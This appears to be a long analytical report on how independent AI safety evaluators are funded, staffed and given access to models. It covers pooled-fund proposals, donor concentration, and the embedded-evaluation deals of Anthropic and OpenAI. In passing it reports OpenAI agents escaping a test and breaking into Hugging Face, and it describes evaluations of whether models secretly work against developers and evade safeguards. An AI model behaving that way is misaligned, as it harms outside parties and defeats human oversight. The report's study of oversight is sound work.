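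On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes the signatories as AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. If evaluators signed it, some of the signatories compete with Accenture for this work.

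The letter set three minimum conditions for an evaluator. Leading AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture's arrangement seems to break the second condition because of the joint business group. Nothing suggests that it breaks the first or that its contract ties payment to the findings. But the third condition is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client that decides each year whether to rehire it. The conditions would also let a developer choose and pay its evaluator directly.

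Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred the network's reporters to press releases that do not mention the conflict. In the announcement, Anthropic said it is paying directly for now because the work is urgent and there is no settled way of funding it, but it believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also said that outside evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models.

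The agreement is not exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use other evaluators under different funding arrangements. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that it was discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. This should discourage leniency, because Accenture would know that someone else might examine the same model. It would help less if Anthropic could decide which evaluator saw which model, or if the evaluators could not publish their findings.

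Urgency is a fair reason to begin with direct payment, because a pooled fund would take years to set up. But it does not explain choosing a company with so much other business at stake.

### What a simulation adds about investors

The fee may be a small part of what a developer has at stake in a test, because investors also look at the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the money developers receive depends on their scores. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, one regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers decide what to spend on research, safety and their products, and the evaluator publishes their scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests).

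The funders (venture capitalists, companies, governments and foundations) divide fixed pools of money among the developers according to scores, sales, news coverage and past accidents. In some versions a language model makes each organisation's decisions, and in others the organisations follow simple rules.

On average, the simulated benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs warrant. A developer that chases scores can therefore raise more money while serving its customers worse. This result follows largely from how Dave and colleagues set the benchmarks and needs, so it should not be treated as a finding about real funders. They set out to test whether keeping a benchmark's questions and weightings secret helps. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a developer's score and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

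The scoring rule also matters to the argument about leniency, because it inflates scores even when the evaluator is honest. Each round the evaluator takes a slightly inaccurate measurement, but the published score is the highest so far, to imitate the way results reach the public. After 40 rounds, a model whose ability never changed would have a published score about two standard deviations of the measurement error above the true value. Publishing only the best result produces the same bias as hiring three evaluators and showing only the most favorable report.

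If real investors behave like the simulated ones, a strict report reduces a developer's funding, which gives the developer more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The simulation contains only one evaluator, so it cannot show whether lenient evaluators would then outcompete strict ones. To support the value of independent audits, Dave and colleagues cite clinical trials and aviation, where compulsory disclosure, audits and accident reports keep information reliable. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test rather than a forecast.

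### Other ways to pay

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Who pays matters less, as long as the payer cannot withdraw funding after a bad report.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer |
| Insurer payment | The insurer, which can pass on the cost in its premiums | The insurer |
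| American drug approval | Drug companies, through compulsory fees | Nobody, as the regulator examines the evidence itself |
| British "skilled person" review of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through compulsory fees | An independent administrator |

**Insurers** want accurate reports because they lose money when a client they thought safe causes damage. In 1894, fire insurers in Chicago helped pay to start Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. But an insurer only cares about losses up to its policy limit. If that limit is $100 million and a model causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears a tenth of the loss. Insurers also compete with each other, and one that demands strict tests might lose clients to one that doesn't.

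Many insurers are currently unsure whether they want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks.

**Levies** are compulsory fees on a whole industry. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. A company cannot take its drug to a more lenient American regulator, which removes the main problem with auditee-pays. But the agency comes to rely on the industry's money, and a government that adopted this model for AI would need many more expert staff.

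Another American levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors. Kalkar and colleagues treat this levy as a model for funding AI evaluation. It is a good precedent for collecting the money, but American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so it is a poor precedent for choosing the examiner.

A company can also give up some control voluntarily. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. So Meta cannot easily punish a member for an unwelcome ruling, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust from time to time. Resource dependence theory would predict that the board worries more about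 this dependence as the money runs down.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that combines a levy with independent assignment. Before the fund could operate, a legislature would have to decide which uses of AI need outside evaluation.

1. **Companies pay in advance.** The law would set a sliding scale based on the expected work, with higher fees for complicated systems and major changes. Leading developers would pay first, and companies that use AI could join them later.
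2. **A separate body approves evaluators.** It would do so for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess a school tutoring program would not cover cyberattacks.
3. **A fund administrator holds the money.** It would sit inside the approving body but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators had a role. A public authority would approve its budget and fees.
4. **Approved evaluators bid for each job.** Each would submit a plan that describes the question, methods and evidence it needs. The administrator would rule out inadequate plans before it compared prices.
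5. **The administrator chooses.** A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest would oversee the choice. Where several evaluators qualified, they would take turns or compete. The company could object if it could document a conflict or a lack of expertise, but it could not pick a replacement.
6. **The fund pays for completed stages of work.** The result would not affect the fee, and an evaluator would not earn more for finding more faults.
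7. **Others check the work.** The approving body would review a random sample of evaluations, as well as the most important ones and those that drew credible complaints. Repeated bad work would stop new assignments. A protected reserve would pay for second tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator could veto.

This keeps most of what seems to have worked in Gujarat, including central payment and surprise checks. The main difference is that a committee assigns most of the work, instead of it being assigned at random. That suits a field of specialists, but it also gives evaluators someone to lobby. They would compete to please the administrator instead of developers, and an evaluator that lost the administrator's favour might have no other source of work. If the committee came to prefer evaluators it already knew, the fund could protect a few incumbents and force the rest to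 close.

Kalkar and colleagues foresee some of this. They would reserve money for training, shared test methods and new entrants, and forbid selection that favours incumbents. With these rules, a pooled fund could support more small evaluators than developers would hire on their own.

The proposal also requires a law, which may be hard to pass. In 2010 the United States Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Congress did not impose independent assignment on rating agencies even two years after a financial crisis, so it may not impose it on AI evaluators before a comparable disaster.

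**The four people who wrote the proposal would probably benefit from it.** All of them belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Two also belong to the company Humane Intelligence and the other two to Civitaas Insights. They argue that the system should cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would create steady demand for the kind of evaluation they promote. Two of them also organise FRAME, a university project that develops shared testing methods, and the fund would give grants for such methods. These interests are a reason to be more careful about their claims on how much evaluation society needs. They don't make the argument for independent assignment wrong, and the Gujarat trial separately supports it.

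### A way to check the view

No study has shown that paid AI evaluators are more lenient than unpaid ones. The evidence from ratings and factories implies that where paid and unpaid evaluators examine the same model for the same risk between 2027 and 2029, the paid ones will report fewer serious problems. It also implies that developers will be less likely to renew contracts with evaluators who publish serious criticism. If developers renewed contracts about as often after harsh reports as after mild ones, that would count strongly against the view, at least for AI.

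Anthropic uses both paid and self-funded evaluators, which could provide the first comparison between the two. The comparison would be rough, because the strictest people may choose to work for organisations that refuse developers' money, and would write strict reports whoever paid them. A developer could deal with this by assigning evaluators to models at random and publishing the assignments in advance.

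## Whether more organisations mean less money for each

Evaluators that refuse developers' money have to raise it elsewhere, and each new one applies to the same donors. But the average funding per evaluator falls only if the number of evaluators grows faster than the total funding. For example, if 10 evaluators share $100 million, they get $10 million each on average. If five more open while the total grows to $300 million, the average doubles to $20 million.

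But an average can rise while most organisations get less. Suppose two of the 15 evaluators receive $240 million between them. The other 13 share $60 million, or about $4.6 million each, less than half the earlier average.

Real grants are uneven too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants totalling $34.3 million, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The average grant was about $390,000, but the median (the middle grant) was about $240,000, and 61 of the 88 were below the average.

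### How much private money there is

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

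For most other funders, the best figures are the rough estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants. The table also includes totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and a figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means there is no figure.

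| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 | Commitments; 2026 expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 at most | over 60 | about 350 | Money directed to grantees; 2026 projected |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | over 130 | Grants still being finalised |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | 30 | 100 | Estimate, then a plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 24 | 35 | 20–40 | Expected payments for all causes; 2026 planned |
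| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 | 20 | Grant programme; 2026 estimated |

None of these figures is a record of money received. Longview, for example, based its 2026 figure on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme behind the OpenAI Foundation's grants, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize" them. The Bulletin, however, treats them as already made and guesses that the year's total will reach $250 million. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, but OpenAI says that its work on model safety will include support for independent testing.

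The Bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, about $50 million more than the donor's own figure, perhaps because the estimate includes policy work. By the Bulletin's numbers, private donors other than two small funds gave about $540 million in 2025 and will give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because a few funders give to one another. Even so, funding seems to have roughly tripled in a year, and **the average per organisation would rise unless the number of organisations also tripled**. To keep pace, the number of evaluators would have to grow from thirteen to about forty.

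Most of the money doesn't go to evaluators, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes four of the thirteen evaluators counted at the start of 2026: METR, RAND, SecureBio and FAR.AI. Their grants add up to $3.2 million, or about 9 per cent of the round. Adding AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, which grade companies' safety frameworks, brings the total to $3.9 million. A third of that was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if other donors also give.

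The biggest new grants may also go to organisations outside the thirteen. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended). It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. None of these three is among the thirteen, and their grants together are equivalent to almost 30 per cent of the $1 billion expected for 2026. Average funding for AI safety organisations could therefore rise steeply while a typical evaluator received little of the increase.

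American non-profits have to publish their tax filings, which can be used to check whether crowding is reducing each evaluator's share of funding. If it is, the median income of the American non-profit evaluators should fall between 2026 and 2028 while donors' total spending rises. This prediction is an inference from the research on charities.

### Whether applicants outnumber grants

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who has helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, recalled struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021 and having plenty in 2024. In 2025 there were even more, and many were growing beyond what the fund could support.

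A year later Coefficient Giving described nearly the opposite problem, with more promising projects than people to work on them. It said its work was limited mainly by its staff's time, although it expects to keep turning down good proposals. Both accounts are believable because Coefficient Giving is now about thirty times the size of the other fund, so an organisation that has grown too large for Tallinn's funding may be the right size for Moskovitz's.

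Coefficient Giving is also adding to the number of organisations. It has started a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, especially people now working at AI companies. It approved an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. In the ecological model, founders enter a field when they see room for another organisation. Here a donor provides the money and recruits the founders, so a rising number of organisations is partly a result of more money and is weak evidence of how crowded the field is.

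AI companies' joint fund is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it has a little over $10 million in total, has paid out two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on narrow research projects. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) reports that the fund received more than 100 proposals for the latest round. With so little money, it must have turned most of them down.

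Evaluators that failed to raise money are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that few fail, because founders seldom announce it. METR gave the clearest sign of need when it asked for funding for all three of its main lines of work in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

Newcomers could still find backers in 2026, which should be difficult in a field past its turning point. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a new non-profit that plans to combine human and AI oversight of models. It had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, before one of its two founders had joined.

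### METR's $71 million

Less than a year after its appeal, METR had commitments of about $71 million, secured over six months, Business Standard reports. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Because the $71 million is commitments rather than money received, the two figures do not show that METR's income has grown at least fivefold.

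Donors may spread a commitment over several years or attach conditions to it. If they pay the $71 million in one year, METR will get 5.2 times its 2024 contributions. If they pay it over three years, METR will get about $23.7 million a year, or 1.7 times its 2024 contributions. The news site Protos doubles the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which makes sense only if donors promise the same amount again every six months.

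METR did not record all of its previous big grant as income in the year it was promised. The Audacious Project, a group of donors who fund large projects together, raised about $38 million in 2024 for work by METR and RAND on dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. That is more than all the contributions METR recorded that year, so at least $3.4 million of it must belong to other years.

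In 2024 METR spent $8.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate. The new commitments would cover more than eight years at the 2024 rate, though METR has grown since. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent, not money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". He meant that evaluators as a group lack a workable business model, which can be true even if the best-known evaluator has plenty of money.

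METR also refuses gifts from AI companies' employees, and its *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts made at those employees' direction. The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes was open to gifts from some of these employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR has acknowledged receiving free model access and computing credits from the companies.

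METR's stricter rule may become expensive. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a lot of new philanthropic money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Many of them will be current employees, whose gifts METR must refuse, so it can't compete with other evaluators for that money. The rule presumably makes METR more credible, which may attract other donors.

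### What investors pay for

Evaluators that sell their services can raise money from investors, who expect a profit. Vals AI, which was not among the thirteen, tests how well models do professional work such as financial analysis. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round.

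Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports the company's claim that its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Without the starting figure, it is hard to tell how large that revenue is. Eightfold growth from $500,000, for example, would make $4 million, a hundredth of the company's valuation.

Two other firms have raised similar or larger sums. Gray Swan, one of the thirteen, raised $40 million. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* notes that 11 recent developers' reports on their models named it as a security evaluator. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products, raised $80 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $800 million (Axios, 2026). The three rounds total $160 million, the same as Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

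This money probably doesn't compete much with donations, because Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor, could not have made a profit by giving the $40 million to METR. *Investing in Vals*, the firm's explanation of the deal, argues that choosing the wrong model can waste a business's time, lose it customers and cost it thousands of dollars. Helping businesses choose models is a different niche from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which has few private buyers.

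Investors' money can still affect the non-profits indirectly. A firm that has to justify a $400 million valuation needs many more clients, and might also offer safety tests to AI companies. Non-profits that charge for their work would then face a rival that could afford to lose money for years.

### Depending on one donor

Two evaluators with the same income can be in very different positions if one has a single donor and the other has ten. Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each donor's share of the total and adding up the results. If three donors give 60, 20 and 20 per cent:

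0.60² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. Here that is 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, so an organisation with these three donors is about as dependent on them as it would be on two or three equal donors. An organisation with a single donor has an index of 1.

Few evaluators publish enough about their donors to calculate this. Epoch AI, which has tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI, does. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. They total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96 per cent. The index is about 0.91, equivalent to having 1.1 equal donors.

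Epoch also does paid work for clients such as OpenAI and the EU's AI Office, so its total income is less concentrated than its donations. The list records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of the $68 million promised over three years and presumably the first year's instalment. If so, a comparison of funders that counted the full grant in 2026 would show about three times what Epoch received from it that year.

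FAR.AI, one of the thirteen, seems in a similar position. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a September 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy of $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for it the same year, most of it in matching pledges. If those were FAR.AI's only donors, its index would be about 0.84, equivalent to 1.2 equal donors, and any other donors would lower it.

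Applied to the Bulletin's estimates for the whole field, the same calculation gives the equivalent of about 1.8 equal funders in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. Concentration is falling even though Coefficient Giving is giving far more, because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation is growing even faster. But some funders share donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both helping to fund Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donors' grants that expects to give about $20 million in its first round.

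Resource dependence theory predicts that Epoch and FAR.AI pay close attention to what Coefficient Giving wants. If Coefficient Giving just wants good research, nobody would notice the dependence until its priorities changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are partly meant to reduce this risk, since a grantee gets the money only if it finds other donors.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

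In November 2022 the field lost a major donor within days, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had opened a charity, the FTX Future Fund, that February. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term problems. The staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

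Some grantees also gave up money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, where METR was then a team, decided to return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. The estate also investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The Center survived and was a Survival and Flourishing Fund grantee in 2025.

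Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for replacement funding. But it also paused most new commitments in the same fields while it reassessed, so organisations that had never received money from FTX could suffer too.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million in 2023 for grants that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised. Even if the whole $24 million increase had gone to FTX's former grantees, it would have replaced only 15 per cent of what the Future Fund had committed. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's distributions fell to $24 million.

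No evaluator is publicly known to have closed because of FTX's collapse, but very few existed at the time. The collapse is therefore better evidence of how donors behave in a crisis than of how many evaluators would survive one.

A similar shock could do more damage now, because much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and the new donors Mowshowitz expects would be selling shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit in early 2025, and Forbes valued that stake at $500 million in November.

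Protos was reporting a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that this stake indirectly pays for METR's evaluations of Anthropic, but did not verify it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. Even if Bass were right about the money, METR would not have broken its own rule, which covers the companies' employees but not their shareholders.

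A fall in AI share prices could reduce donations, investment and company funding together. The concentration index does not measure this risk, because it treats donors as independent. Epoch invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. However, a crash would shrink its savings just as its donors became poorer.

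Some of the money is less exposed. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, reported $10.1 billion in assets and holds hundreds of public stocks. But if Coefficient Giving halved its 2026 budget for any reason, the $500 million loss would nearly equal what all the private funders gave in 2025.

### Public grants to outside researchers

Governments also pay for research outside their own institutes. The largest example is the British institute's Alignment Project, whose 60 grants average £450,000. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and that the project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The grants total £27 million, or about $36 million, which is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round.

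The institute's joint fund increases private money for the field only if the other funders would have given less without it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That money was new to the field if OpenAI would otherwise have kept it. If OpenAI would have given the same amount directly to researchers, its contribution added no money, but it did let the institute choose the recipients.

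Public money could also lead private donors to give less because they think the problem is taken care of. There is little sign of this so far. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026, while the British project was starting and making its first grants. It says it is giving more because it believes powerful AI may arrive soon. Donors might have given still more without the public grants, but nobody seems to have studied this.

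The size and purpose of the grants matter more to evaluators than who pays for them. The grants fund research projects, and even the largest, at £1 million, would have covered only about a sixth of METR's spending in 2024. An evaluator could use one to develop a new test, but would still need donors or clients to pay for the staff who run it on each new model.

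## Whether they compete for staff, access to models and influence

An evaluator that can pay for more staff still has to find qualified people. METR had about 30 employees in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and fewer than 50 in October, despite the money it had raised in between. CNBC (2026) reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 over the year. But Vals AI can probably recruit more widely because its tests cover professional work. METR needs people who can judge whether an AI company has understood its own model, and most people with that experience work at AI companies.

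### Who else wants the staff

Business Standard reports that METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000. That is far more than governments usually pay, but AI companies can also offer shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

| Employer | Amount | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million | 2025 | Average stock award, on top of salary |
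| METR | $503,000 | 2026 | Highest advertised salary |
| American federal government | $195,200 | 2025 | Top of the standard pay scale |
| British institute | About £145,000 ($193,000) | 2025 | Highest advertised package for technical staff |

The figures measure different things, but the gaps are large enough that METR could outbid a state institute for a researcher and an AI company could outbid METR.

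People move in both directions between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate their models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre, as Transformer notes. Tomek Korbak was at the British institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research when they led a joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning in July 2025. Both later joined OpenAI.

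AI companies also recruit from one another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, in February 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

None of these people moved from one evaluator to another. This is weak evidence, because such moves rarely make the news, but together with the pay figures it suggests that **METR's main rivals for staff are the AI companies**. State institutes compete with both the companies and the better-funded evaluators. The companies also train many of the people who later work for evaluators.

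Training programmes also add to the supply of staff. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has run since 2021. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship offering independent researchers money and mentoring, and FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were expanding similar programmes. The company programmes may help evaluators less than they seem to, because fellows also get to know a possible employer. New researchers would also need more experience before they could lead an investigation inside a company.

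A small team can check only a limited amount of material. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. More time might have helped them as much as more people.

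### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies then tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

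A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on. On 15 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
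| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

METR is the only evaluator on the third level. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

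Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio is on the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's Faculty and was in talks with Hugging Face.

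Six people are between an eighth and a sixth of METR's staff. Putting a team of that size inside each of four developers would require 24 people, about half of METR's staff or more. The shortage of staff therefore limits how much access even a favoured evaluator can use.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz describes most of the terms.

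| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Findings, with possible redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
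| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR can decide what to look for within the run that OpenAI selected. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

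Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published rules on what an evaluator can reveal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

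A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after verifying it independently, for example from system records, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what was left out.

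These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

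OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This helps somewhat, but an employee with a complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contract work. This seems right, because the main readers of that work will be the people whose models Goodfire studies.

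Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding how to test a model and controlling what the test runs on, such as the computers and the model itself. In the African projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the test design had at most partial independence. METR will be in a similar position at OpenAI, because it will choose its own tests but depend on OpenAI for the data and systems.

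### Who was left out

Four of the thirteen evaluators counted at the start of 2026 had places in these two programmes by late November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio. The other nine had no announced place: RAND, AVERI, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, HAL, Irregular, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs.

Some of the organisations missing from OpenAI's list may not want an office inside the company. Gray Swan, for instance, can attack a model's safeguards without one. The absence of Redwood Research, which is not one of the thirteen, is more surprising because its researchers had worked with METR on both the Hugging Face investigation and a test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

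Neither company has announced a maximum number of places. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase and plans to work with more outside organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But every additional evaluator takes up employees' time and is another possible source of leaks to rivals, so evaluators are likely to compete for places even without a fixed limit.

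Confidential benchmarks might reduce this competition. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on benchmarks in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. Outsiders could then run secret tests without working inside the company. These tests would not replace interviews with staff or a search of internal records.

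### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, while it was negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

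Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied doing. The three researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

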